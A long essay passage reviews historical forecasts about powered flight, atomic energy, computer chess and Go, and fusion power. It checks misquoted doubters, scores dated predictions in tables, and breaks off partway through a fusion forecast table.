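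Newcomb had wanted a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. Octave Chanute, an American railway engineer, got stiffness by bracing two wings, one above the other, with struts and wires like a bridge. His team flew a glider built this way in 1896. The engines Newcomb discussed ran on steam or electricity, although Alberto Santos-Dumont had won a prize in Paris in 1901 by flying an airship with a gasoline motor, as Chanute recounted in a 1904 survey reproduced by Today in Science History. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine was made of spruce, muslin and steel wire, with a gasoline engine of about 12 horsepower. It carried about 750 pounds, including the pilot, on 510 square feet of wing at about 30 miles per hour.

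Yudkowsky, in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, cites human flight as a case of scientists "just completely making up their pessimism". That is unfair to Newcomb, who reasoned from accepted physics. But in the same post Yudkowsky asks whether a smarter scientist could have seen the mistake coming, and Newcomb fails that test, because Bell had seen the mistake and Newcomb knew of his objection.

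Newcomb concluded that nobody could combine known materials, machinery and forces into a practicable machine by which men would "fly long distances through the air", and he called his demonstration of this as complete as any demonstration of a physical fact could be. The Wrights' best flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet, which didn't strictly refute him, but their 24-mile flight in October 1905 did. Newcomb still printed the claim in his 1906 book, in whose preface he spoke of bringing the material up to date. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted it again in 1911, after Harry Atwood had flown from St. Louis to New York.

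His confidence also did some damage. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account on a website about the Wrights, nearly everyone in the United States dismissed the first reports of their flights, partly because important scientists had already explained why such flights were impossible.

### The admiral, the newspaper and the people who paid

Rear Admiral George Melville, engineer-in-chief of the US Navy, wrote in the *North American Review* in December 1901 that "outside of the proven impossible" there was probably no better example of speculation becoming fanciful than attempts to imitate the birds. People like to quote that line, but the passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Unquote* (2012) also includes a qualification. Melville wrote that man was no nearer to flying than ages ago "so far as the hope of a commercial solution of the problem is concerned".

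The longer extracts in Searcher's *The Millennium Issue* (2000) make Melville's position clearer. He allowed that someone might build a machine "small enough to fly and large enough to carry himself", but thought the strength of materials would prevent a larger one. He saw no basis for hopes that airships or flying machines would be safe and successful in commercial transport or as weapons. He mainly doubted their practical value, and the scaling argument supported that doubt. Ten years after he wrote, Italian airmen were dropping bombs in Libya.

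The astronomer William Pickering made similar mistakes after the Wrights had flown. In the passage quoted by Searcher, he dismissed the idea of giant machines carrying crowds across the Atlantic as visionary. He also reasoned that the power needed rises as the cube of the speed, so a machine that reaches 40 miles per hour on 30 horsepower would need 30 × (100/40)³, or about 470, to reach 100. He saw no hope of matching the racing speeds of locomotives or cars with existing devices. His calculation is right for a machine whose shape never changes, an assumption Newcomb had also made. In 1912 a French monoplane passed 100 miles per hour on about 140 horsepower.

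The *New York Times* published the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* on 9 October 1903, two days after a machine designed by Samuel Langley, secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, failed and slid off its launching ramp into the Potomac. The writer accepted that Langley's equations were probably right, but argued that no workshop could build to them exactly and that a flying machine left too little margin for error. The writer then drew a comparison with evolution: if a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to learn to fly well, and a wingless one ten thousand, then a machine, which cannot try, might need from one million to ten million.

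The 1903 New York Times editorial mockingly questioned how soon people would fly, and the journalist who wrote it did no engineering calculation to reach the figure. Edwards (2025), in *In 1903, the New York Times predicted …*, changed the range to "at least 10,000,000 years" and credited the newspaper with the words "Not in our lifetime", which are not in the editorial.

The point about margins was fair, and Langley had made it himself in *The Langley Aerodrome* (1902). He explained that engineers normally make an iron column strong enough for five or ten times its load, but a flying machine built this way would be too heavy to leave the ground. So every part had to be close to breaking, and when one broke, his team strengthened it and went on.

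The War Department had given Langley $50,000 for this work in 1898, so the doubters didn't speak for everyone. The inventor Nikola Tesla defended the spending in a letter dated 8 October, the day after the crash. Tesla (1903) called the press criticism ridiculous, wrote that Langley understood the problem better than "any other man on this globe", and insisted that his success did not depend on chance. Another defender, in *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, answered the newspapers more modestly that no scientist succeeds in every experiment. Langley's second attempt, on 8 December, also failed, and the *Times* urged him to stop wasting his time and money. Tesla had expected Langley to succeed, but the Wrights flew nine days later, having spent about a thousand dollars of their own.

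Chanute was a better guide than any of them. In *Chanute Experiments* he describes spending seven or eight years dropping paper models, then throwing muslin-winged gliders loaded with bricks from a rooftop. He tried full-sized machines only after Lilienthal had shown that people could glide. Newcomb treated centuries of failure as a sign that the problem might be insoluble, while Chanute, in the *Conclusion* to his survey of those failures, asked how they could help bring about "eventual success".

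### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The most striking doubter of flight is Wilbur Wright. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, as Ord quotes it, Wright confessed that in 1901, two years before he flew, he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years.

Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting* offers three other explanations of Wright's story. Wright may have invented it because it made the achievement look greater, his memory of it may have become exaggerated over seven years, or he may have spoken in frustration without meaning to make a forecast. Aird adds that even if Wright meant the forecast, it was one private remark in years of work and tells us little about the forecasts that experts publish. A critic in the comments replied that Aird had checked the story, found it accurate and produced no evidence against the usual reading.

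The critic is right that Aird was speculating, but there is some evidence for the third explanation. The remark followed a disappointing summer in which the brothers' glider had produced much less lift than published tables predicted. Fred Kelly, the biographer who worked with Orville, gives the figure as a thousand years rather than fifty, which suggests that it was not a careful estimate. The brothers then went home, built a wind tunnel and had a much better glider by the next autumn, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had seriously expected to fail for fifty years. The story shows how discouraging a problem can look to the people closest to solving it, which is part of what Yudkowsky wanted it to show, but the remark is poor evidence if treated as a timing forecast.

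### Moonshine and ten per cent

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. People who quote him seldom mention that, as *The Times* reported the speech, he had just called firing protons at atoms a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy. He was right about protons, because nearly all of them miss, and the experimenter uses far more energy than the few hits release. This was a reason to doubt that method, but he extended the doubt to every method.

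The physicist Leo Szilard read the report and thought of a different method. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it, and if a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, the reaction could keep itself going. Ord says that this happened "the very next morning", though he acknowledges in a footnote that historians dispute the date and how much Szilard had worked out. Szilard knew of no element that would behave this way, and neither did anyone else until the discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938. Fermi's reactor first ran in December 1942, so for nine years Rutherford's dismissal accurately described what anyone could do.

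Aird found the quick refutation of Rutherford's dismissal less surprising because the dismissal had provoked Szilard. Aird's critic thought this made the case stronger, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that effect. The critic seems right if the lesson is that technology is hard to predict, but the case is less convincing as a sign that Rutherford had misjudged the physics of his day.

Rutherford may also have known better and been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon, a possibility Ord takes from a 2011 paper by the historian John Jenkins. Ord argues that even so, the public could not trust confident statements by leading authorities. Aird accepts this only where experts might have a reason to play down a danger. That restriction is sensible, because an expert who fears a bomb has a motive to call it moonshine, but this is no reason to distrust a chemist who doubts a new battery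 and has nothing to conceal.

Fermi's "remote possibility" needs less correction. He meant ten per cent by it, so Aird doubts that it was much of a forecasting failure. One commenter disagreed, arguing that if Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible four years before he built one, he lacked most of the information he needed, and that this is why such forecasts are hard.

When Fermi gave his ten per cent estimate, physicists had only just learned of fission and hadn't yet established how many neutrons it released. Yudkowsky later wrote in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* that the estimate might have been justified, because every route to a nuclear weapon may depend on uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. If there had been much less of it in the ground, bombs would have been almost impossible to make without particle accelerators.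 He still couldn't see why the figure should be ten per cent rather than two or fifty.

Yudkowsky also cites the public's surprise at Hiroshima. Aird objects that secrecy explains much of that surprise. The British, Germans and Soviets had their own nuclear programmes, while Harry Truman, as vice-president, was not told of the American one.

### Quotations that fall apart

Some of the most popular quotations are misattributed. Charles Duell, head of the US Patent Office, supposedly declared in 1899 that "everything that can be invented has been invented", but researchers have found no record of it. In his report for that year, Duell described a rising number of patents and quoted President McKinley on the country's need for invention. The words appear in a joke in the British magazine *Punch* from about the same time.

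Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, is supposed to have said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. Ciavarella's *A collection of "this cannot work" statements* includes the line, but nobody has found it in Watson's speeches or papers. IBM has suggested that it comes from a remark by his son, who told shareholders in 1953 that the company had expected five orders from a sales trip for its new computer but received eighteen. If so, the original remark was about demand exceeding expectations.

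Ken Olsen, founder of the computer maker DEC, seems to have said in 1977 that nobody had any reason to want a computer in the home. He later explained that he meant a central machine that would run the house, controlling the lights and doors. This explanation served his interests, so it deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the fact that he had a computer at home himself.

Ciavarella also lists a 1949 forecast from *Popular Mechanics* that future computers "may weigh no more than 1.5 tons". The writer was an enthusiast predicting a twentyfold reduction from the 30-ton ENIAC, and he underestimated the progress to come. The same list places Admiral William Leahy, who said that the atomic bomb would never go off, in the "US Atomic Bomb Project", but he was the president's chief of staff and spoke as an expert in ordinary explosives. His remark appears to be real, since Truman reported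 it in his memoirs.

The radio pioneer Lee de Forest was right when others doubted him, but that evidently did not keep him from becoming a doubter himself. In 1913, as Searcher recounts, a prosecutor charged him with fraud, partly for his "absurd and deliberately misleading" statements that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic. A jury acquitted him. In 1926 he dismissed a manned voyage to the Moon as a dream worthy of Jules Verne.

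Quotations from enthusiasts can be unreliable too. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, as predicting that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Critics have used the line against the field ever since, but Minsky denied saying it. Darrach also reported that other researchers found the timetable somewhat hopeful and often suggested fifteen years. If that reporting is sound, researchers were optimistic even if Minsky never made the prediction. Herbert Simon's forecasts are much safer evidence because he published them under his own name.

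### How far to trust the lists

People who copy a quotation tend to drop its conditions and reasons first. "Not with known materials" becomes "never", and a ten per cent chance becomes a denial. This makes the doubters look more absolute than they were. It also turns doubts about method, timing or value into claims that the technology was impossible, which are the easiest to refute. Darrach's version of Minsky shows that the same process can make an enthusiast sound bolder.

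Aird checked the first and last quotations in a list of flight's doubters that Yudkowsky had linked to. He could substantiate the first, but found the last only on inspirational pages that gave no source. Two checks can't establish an error rate, but they match the pattern among the famous cases, where the person quoted often did doubt the technology but the quotation was invented or shortened.

A quotation without a source should therefore not be used as evidence until somebody finds the original. A date and page number, such as Searcher gives for Melville, make a quotation good evidence that a particular person doubted, but a reader still needs the full text to learn what kind of doubt it was. Reading the original can also make a doubter look worse. Newcomb looks worse in his full essay than in any list, because the essay includes Bell's objection and Newcomb's admission that it was correct.

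## Who was right about chess and Go?

Forecasts about board games are easier to score than remarks about flight. A program either beats a named player or doesn't, the date is recorded, and two of the best-known doubters bet money on their opinion. The same dispute also happened twice, because people who had just watched a computer win at chess said that Go was different.

### Simon's forecasts

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, told a meeting of operations researchers that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. He also forecast that within the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer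 programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints his evidence. One computer was already designing small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several had been programmed with the rudiments of chess.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. His other forecasts are harder to date. No computer had proved an important new theorem by 1967. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that problem counts as important, this forecast was also about thirty years late. Most psychological theories of 1967 were not programs, and critics disagreed about whether to accept the music computers wrote.

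Simon, however, regarded all four forecasts as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. He wrote this in an email exchange about where he had published the chess forecast (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Simon had given a date for his forecast, so his verdict makes sense only if the direction of a forecast counts and its date doesn't.

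In 1960 he also wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early AI forecasts to read them in context, found that Simon went on to list jobs where people would keep their greatest advantage over machines, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. The context makes the forecast less extreme, but it was still false in 1980.

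Simon was extrapolating from very little. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a reduced six-by-six board. The program Simon then wrote with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

The story of the ten-year-old comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote a hostile review of the field for the RAND Corporation. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) looked back over the nine years since the Los Alamos program and found only one improvement. Computers now played on a full-sized board, though still badly. Two years before Simon's deadline, he wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess".

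He explained the failure by distinguishing two things chess players do. "Counting out" is working through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. "Zeroing in" is noticing, before any counting, that part of the board deserves attention, for instance because a rook there has no defender. Simon and his colleagues had themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so people couldn't be finding the rook by counting out.

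Computers could only go through positions one by one, and the number of positions multiplies with every move ahead. Programmers tried to limit the search with heuristics, rules of thumb for discarding unpromising moves. Dreyfus objected that every such rule so far either threw out some good moves or left too many to examine, and he doubted that better rules would help much. To decide whether a piece is in danger, for example, a program has to know whether capturing it would expose a check and who is ahead, and some of those facts depend on which pieces are in danger.

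Dreyfus's critics reduced his claim to a slogan. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) put it under the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by a digression headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, had arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and it beat him easily. A newsletter for AI researchers then printed the game with Dreyfus's line about amateur chess as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

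Dreyfus was right about the sentence, which is in the present tense and described the programs he knew. But elsewhere in the same report he put chess and Go in a class of activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and forecast that significant developments there "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Papert pointed out that if Mac Hack's creditable tournament chess counted as a significant development, Dreyfus's theory had failed. If it didn't count, then the limit that Dreyfus called "near" lay beyond the ability of most human players.

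Papert also found the weak point in Dreyfus's reasoning, which was that it left out the numbers. Dreyfus had put checkers, at which programs already did well, in an easier class than chess. Papert took about 30 legal moves as typical for a chess position and 7 for checkers. Looking six moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, therefore means following 30⁶ sequences in chess, or 729 million, and 7⁶ in checkers, or about 118,000. The difference is enormous but only one of quantity, since a computer able to follow 729 million sequences can look six moves ahead in chess and about ten in checkers. Papert asked what a machine with a million times the capacity might do, and complained that Dreyfus's theory took account of "no number between “twenty” and “enormous”". Deep Blue later examined roughly 200 million positions a second. Newcomb had made a similar mistake about flying machines,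 showing that the difficulty grows with size but never calculating the size at which flight becomes impossible.

The report's doubts about method have held up much better. Muehlhauser expected to side with the people who thought Dreyfus was misinformed, but changed his mind when he read the report. He judged its criticism of 1960s approaches to be "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He attributed some of the dispute to loose wording. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when other passages show that he meant a computer running the programs of the day, which handled symbols by explicit rules that people had written. Muehlhauser also found that AI researchers hardly answered the report, and often misrepresented it when they did. He admits that he read it knowing how the next fifty years had gone, and can't be sure that it would have persuaded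 him in 1965.

The judgement fits Dreyfus's chapter on machine translation better than his pages on chess. By his account, American agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on translation in ten years and learned mainly how complicated language is, and the methods they were paying for never produced good translations. In chess he was right that programs wouldn't get far by copying the way masters discard moves. Around 1970 programmers made one of their important advances when they gave up most of that pruning and instead searched nearly every move to a certain depth. But Dreyfus had concluded that digital computers couldn't play well by any means, much as Rutherford had gone from a sound doubt about protons to a doubt about every source of atomic power. Dreyfus had observed in a footnote to his own report that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, those without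 had done as well or better, and this should have made him question his conclusion.

He also forecast, in a passage his critics passed over, that a chess player who could zero in on an area and then have a machine count out the alternatives "would be a formidable opponent". Kasparov played in the first event to pair players with machines this way, in 1998.

### Levy's bet

In August 1968, David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher from Stanford, in a friendly game at a conference party in Edinburgh. McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) reports that Levy offered to bet £500 against this, and that McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half. Levy was earning £895 a year, but he recalls in *The History of Computer Chess Part 5* that he was "so confident."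 Other researchers later joined the bet, raising the total to £1,250.

According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy saw no point in a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough. In 1978 he played Chess 4.7, which ran on a mainframe, at an exhibition in Toronto. He lost one game but won the match and the bet.

In a 1973 passage reproduced by PaperBackSwap, Levy wrote that he would win the bet and would still win if it ran for another ten years. He was right about both. He was then "tempted to speculate" that no program would earn the title of International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. In 1988 Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game, and in 1989 it beat Levy himself. International Master is the rank below grandmaster, so judged by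 playing strength rather than formal title, his prediction about the title was off by about twelve years.

Levy was skeptical because there had been little conceptual progress in two decades. He was right about that, but programs kept getting stronger without it, largely because faster computers let them search deeper.

Expert opinion shifted toward computers well before one beat the world chess champion. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a panel of experts in 1984 could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. Around 1990, a preface to a book on computer chess, reproduced by *ComputerChess History*, noted that machines sold in shops were playing at master level and described the world champion's defeat as "in sight", about seven years before it happened.

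### Go

After Deep Blue, people who wanted a game that computers couldn't master pointed to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player typically has a couple of hundred legal moves each turn, and in the middle of a game it is hard to tell who is ahead. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, the statistician I. J. Good said in 1965 that Go would be harder to program than chess. He was right, as computers took nineteen years longer to beat a top player at Go than at chess.

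In July 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, told the *New York Times* that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. His prediction was easy to believe at the time. Since 1987 a Taiwanese foundation had offered prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals, including over a million dollars for a win on equal terms. Other prizes were for games in which the program had a handicap, meaning extra stones placed on the board before the game began. When the prizes ended after 2001, programs had won only those for handicaps of eleven stones or more.

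Players of Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, made a better forecast that summer. In August, Finney (1997) reported in *Re: Computers and games* that they saw about a 60 per cent chance that a computer would be Go champion before 2020. A single event can't show whether the players were well calibrated, but theirs is the best long-range forecast on record for either game.

Meanwhile, Darren Cook, a software developer, was asking Go programmers and others when a program would reach first dan, the level of a strong amateur. John Tromp, a researcher who played at about that level, thought their answers were too optimistic and offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted, and in the last days of 2010 they held the match in London, where Tromp beat a program called Many Faces of Go by four games to none.

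The bet was closer than its score suggests. Tromp had improved since 1997, and the site computer-go.info lists him as a second-dan player by the time of the match. A stronger program, Zen, should in theory have beaten him, but its author didn't enter it. Zen played Tromp in January 2012 and won three games to one. Onlookers picked the right winner both times. Most who gave an opinion in 2010 favoured Tromp, and in a forum poll recorded in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (2012), Zen led 16 votes to 11 just before the rematch.

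David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, had said in 1997 that brute-force search was worthless for Go. Programs had since improved because of a new method, which the French programmer Rémi Coulom called Monte Carlo tree search. In 2006 he entered a tournament with a program that used it and won, as ChessBase's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol* describes. Such a program plays thousands of partly random games from the current position to the end. It spends more of these trial games on the moves that have won most often so far, then plays the move with the best results. It therefore needs no rule for judging a half-finished game, and it gets stronger on a faster computer, which the best earlier Go programs hardly did.

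Even Coulom told *Wired* in 2014 that a program might beat a top professional without a handicap in maybe ten years, though he added that he didn't like making predictions. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reports that Elon Musk, an early investor in the London company DeepMind, said in 2016 that experts had thought victory was ten years away, and that some researchers had said it would never come.

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Fortune (2016) called it the first time a computer had beaten a professional without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and in March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a player of the highest professional rank, 4–1. Lee had expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. The day before the first game, users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open put AlphaGo's chance of winning at 65 per cent.

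### The scores

In the table, "early" means that the forecaster predicted a date before the event happened, and "late" means that the predicted date was after it. The row for the philosopher Nick Bostrom comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he noted that Go programs had been gaining about one dan a year.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Kind of doubt | Outcome | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
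| Simon | 1957 | Computer chess champion within ten years | None (enthusiast) | 1997 | 30 early |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Real progress at chess and Go needs a new kind of computer | Method, covering all digital computers | Digital computers won at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 | Wrong, no date given |
| McCarthy | 1968 | A program will be able to beat Levy within ten years | None (enthusiast) | 1989 | 11 early |
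| Levy | 1968 | No program will beat him within ten years | Timing | He won in 1978 | 0 |
| Levy | 1973 | No program of International Master standard before 2000 | Timing | About 1988 | 12 late |
| Levy | 1973 | A computer champion is science fiction | Impossibility, loosely put | 1997 | Wrong, no date given |
| Hut | 1997 | Perhaps a hundred years before a computer wins at Go | Timing | 2016 | 81 late |
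| Foresight Exchange players | 1997 | 60 per cent chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 | None | 2016 | 0 |
| Tromp | 1997 | No program will beat him before 2011 | Timing | He won in 2010 and lost in 2012 | 0 |
| Coulom | 2014 | Maybe ten years before a program beats a top professional | Timing | 2016 | 8 late |
| Bostrom | 2014 | About a decade, if the trend holds | Timing | 2016 | 8 late |
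| Lee Sedol | 2016 | He will beat AlphaGo in March | Timing | He lost | Under 1 |

The doubts that came true, Levy's in 1968 and Tromp's, covered ten and thirteen years. Doubts with no date, or with a date a century off, failed. The short-dated doubts deserve less credit than they seem to, because most decades don't contain the event, so a doubt about a single decade is usually right whether or not the doubter knows anything. Someone who predicted in 1957, and every ten years after that, that no computer would become chess champion in the coming decade would have been right in 1957, 1967 and 1977 and wrong only in 1987. An enthusiast who repeated Simon's forecast on the same dates would have been wrong three times and then right.

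Levy and Tromp had relevant knowledge, because each was comparing the programs of his time with his own level of play. But Levy's 1973 guess about when a program would earn the International Master title, which he already held, was for 27 years ahead, and he was off by twelve years. Short-range predictions can also fail, as Lee's did for a match only a few weeks away. He had studied AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, but the program had five months to improve after playing them.

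Yudkowsky claims that an invention two years off looks much the same to experts as one fifty years off. Go supports this fairly well, since one of the people who knew most about Go programs guessed that a computer victory was ten years away when it was two. Chess doesn't, because specialists could foresee a computer victory about seven years ahead.

### Would a trend line have done better?

A forecaster could have ignored both camps and extended the trend in past results. Chess players' Elo ratings are calculated from their wins and losses, and a Swedish association has long rated programs the same way. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) charts the best program's rating for each year from 1985. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, ratings rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, and the biggest jump, in 2008, equaled only four years of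 ordinary progress.

Someone who extended that line correctly would have expected the best program to pass the best human in about 2006. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, that is when it happened on the Swedish list, nine years after Deep Blue's match. The Swedish testers rated programs on ordinary computers, whereas IBM had built special chips, and one match win doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. Even a nine-year error is much smaller than Simon's thirty-year one.

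The trend in computer chess was not useful for forecasting until results began to improve. In 1965 Dreyfus had nine years of results showing almost no improvement, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have agreed with him, two years before Mac Hack.

The best long series for Go is the handicap a program needed to beat a professional. In 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap. Zen beat Masaki Takemiya with four stones in March 2012 and another top professional with three in June 2013. The handicap fell by six stones in just under five years, or about one and a quarter a year. At that pace, programs would have needed no handicap by late 2015. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui without one in October 2015.

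The close fit is unreliable because it rests on a few games against different opponents, and the British Go Association wonders how seriously the professionals took them. Coulom's program Crazy Stone still received a four-stone handicap when it beat a top professional in 2014, and adding that game to the series would have shown progress stalling. Bostrom used amateur ranks instead and arrived at a date of about 2024. Neither trend line accounted for the neural networks that DeepMind had added to AlphaGo, which learned from examples which moves were promising and who was winning, or for the strength it gained by running them on Google's computers.

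So for both games, a trend line would have given better forecasts than Simon, Hut and Dreyfus did, with errors of up to nine years, but not better than Levy's or Tromp's bet. The trend could also be tested over a long period. Programs took some forty years to go from beginner to champion level in chess, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) estimates that the same progress in Go took more than thirty.

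### What winning was supposed to mean

The enthusiasts of the 1950s cared about chess because they thought it held the secret of intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck in which the young researchers believe that anyone who got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. They therefore expected a computer champion to think like a person. Dreyfus agreed that good chess required human-like thinking, but he thought their programs were hopeless. He believed that a machine without a human kind of awareness would never play well.

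Deep Blue was a champion that could only play chess. Papert had seen this possibility in 1968, when he warned against assuming that a machine must work the way our own minds seem to work to get the same result. He cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which was not designed to imitate human thought and had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

People then held the same belief about Go. Fotland said in 1997 that a Go program would have to play smart like a person. In 2002 he said that writing a strong one would teach more about human-like thinking than chess had (The Kurzweil Library, *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future*, 2002). One blogger had expected much the same and was sad to see Zen win by playing out thousands of semi-random games (*Computers are very good at the game of Go*, 2012). A reader replied that Go and chess interest us because we find them difficult. If they drew on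 ordinary human thinking, the reader argued, we would all be good at them, so we shouldn't expect a program that masters them to teach us much about how we think.

AlphaGo partly vindicated Dreyfus. One of its networks picked out a few promising moves without searching ahead, and the program then searched ahead from those, which is close to what Dreyfus called zeroing in followed by counting out. Dreyfus had also quoted a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that recognising patterns might take a machine in which no single component has a simple function. Neural networks fit that description, but they run on the digital computers that Dreyfus had ruled out.

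AlphaGo, too, could play only one game. People who cite chess and Go against doubters of machine intelligence in general are therefore citing victories by narrow machines, which neither side forecast because both thought a champion would need broad intelligence. The results refute Dreyfus on chess and Go, but not his doubt that the programs of the 1960s would lead to general intelligence, which was correct.

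## Have the doubters of fusion power been right?

Computers beat the world chess champion thirty years later than Herbert Simon had forecast. Enthusiasts for fusion power have been wrong by even longer, and nobody has yet sold electricity from a fusion plant. People who cite past hype as a reason to doubt new technology therefore point to fusion, much as people who cite past skeptics' mistakes point to flight.

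Nuclear fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy, as happens in the sun. IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history of the subject by an American think tank, explains why it is so hard to do on Earth. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if the fuel is hot enough, dense enough and stays together for long enough. Even the easiest fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, needs about a hundred million degrees. At that heat it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles that no solid container can hold. Researchers either keep it off the walls with magnets, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, or use lasers to squeeze a tiny capsule of fuel so fast that it fuses before it flies apart. (The need for such heat is one reason physicists doubted cold fusion, a 1989 claim of fusion at room temperature.)

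News reports often run three achievements together:

- Scientific breakeven means that the reactions release more energy than the lasers or heaters deliver to the fuel. Physicists call the ratio Q, so breakeven is a Q above 1.
- Net electricity means that a plant generates more electricity than all its own equipment uses.
- Competitive power means that somebody sells that electricity at a price customers will pay.

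### The dated forecasts

Early forecasters had some reason for optimism. Engineers built a fission reactor four years after physicists discovered fission, and a hydrogen bomb after less than three years of development. In 1951 Lyman Spitzer, who started the fusion programme at Princeton, planned a series of three machines. He expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, he expected the last machine, in effect a prototype power reactor, to be running within a decade. He wanted it to reach 100 million degrees, but by the late 1960s it had reached only one million.

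The most famous forecast of fusion power came from the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955. According to Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955), he predicted that people would be generating useful electricity from fusion by 1975. Some scientists thought this highly optimistic, but he insisted that he was being conservative. His wording in the speech, as quoted by the Indian think tank Gateway House, was more careful. He said that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades, which a laboratory success might satisfy. But he added that this would solve the world's energy problems forever, so he evidently meant more than a laboratory success. At the next Geneva conference, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, he told reporters that it would take "twenty minus two"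 more years.

Other experts doubted him at the time. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion power a long-range project. Time's *Monster Conference* (1958) reported that Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, guessed that success would not come "before the end of the 20th century".

Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints a February 1968 report headed "Power within 30 years". It quotes a scientist who thought the work was going so well that full-scale development could begin within five years. Yet researchers still did not know whether they could confine a plasma long enough to be useful. The first strong results, from Soviet tokamaks, came out later that year, and British scientists confirmed them in 1969. In 1971 Richard Post, who had led fusion research at the Livermore laboratory in California,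 predicted fusion power in 1990.

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration published the most detailed forecast in *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement* (1976). It described five levels of effort, called Logics, and estimated when each would produce a demonstration reactor, the last step before commercial plants.

| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in billions of 1978 dollars |
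|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Rising moderately | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III | Ample but limited | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | A secondary constraint | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V | Every reasonable request met | About 1990 | 20.1 |

By these figures, going slowly would save no money, because the laboratories would have to run for more years. The planners also warned that the date depended on results. Even with Logic III money, postponing one decision from 1979 to 1983 could delay the reactor until 2004.

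The next table compares the main forecasts with events up to December 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer | 1951 | Prototype power reactor in about ten years, if control proved possible | None yet |
| Bhabha | 1955 | Controlled release of fusion energy by 1975 | Scientific breakeven in 2022, 47 years late; no plant yet |
| Teller | 1958 | No success before 2000 | Right |
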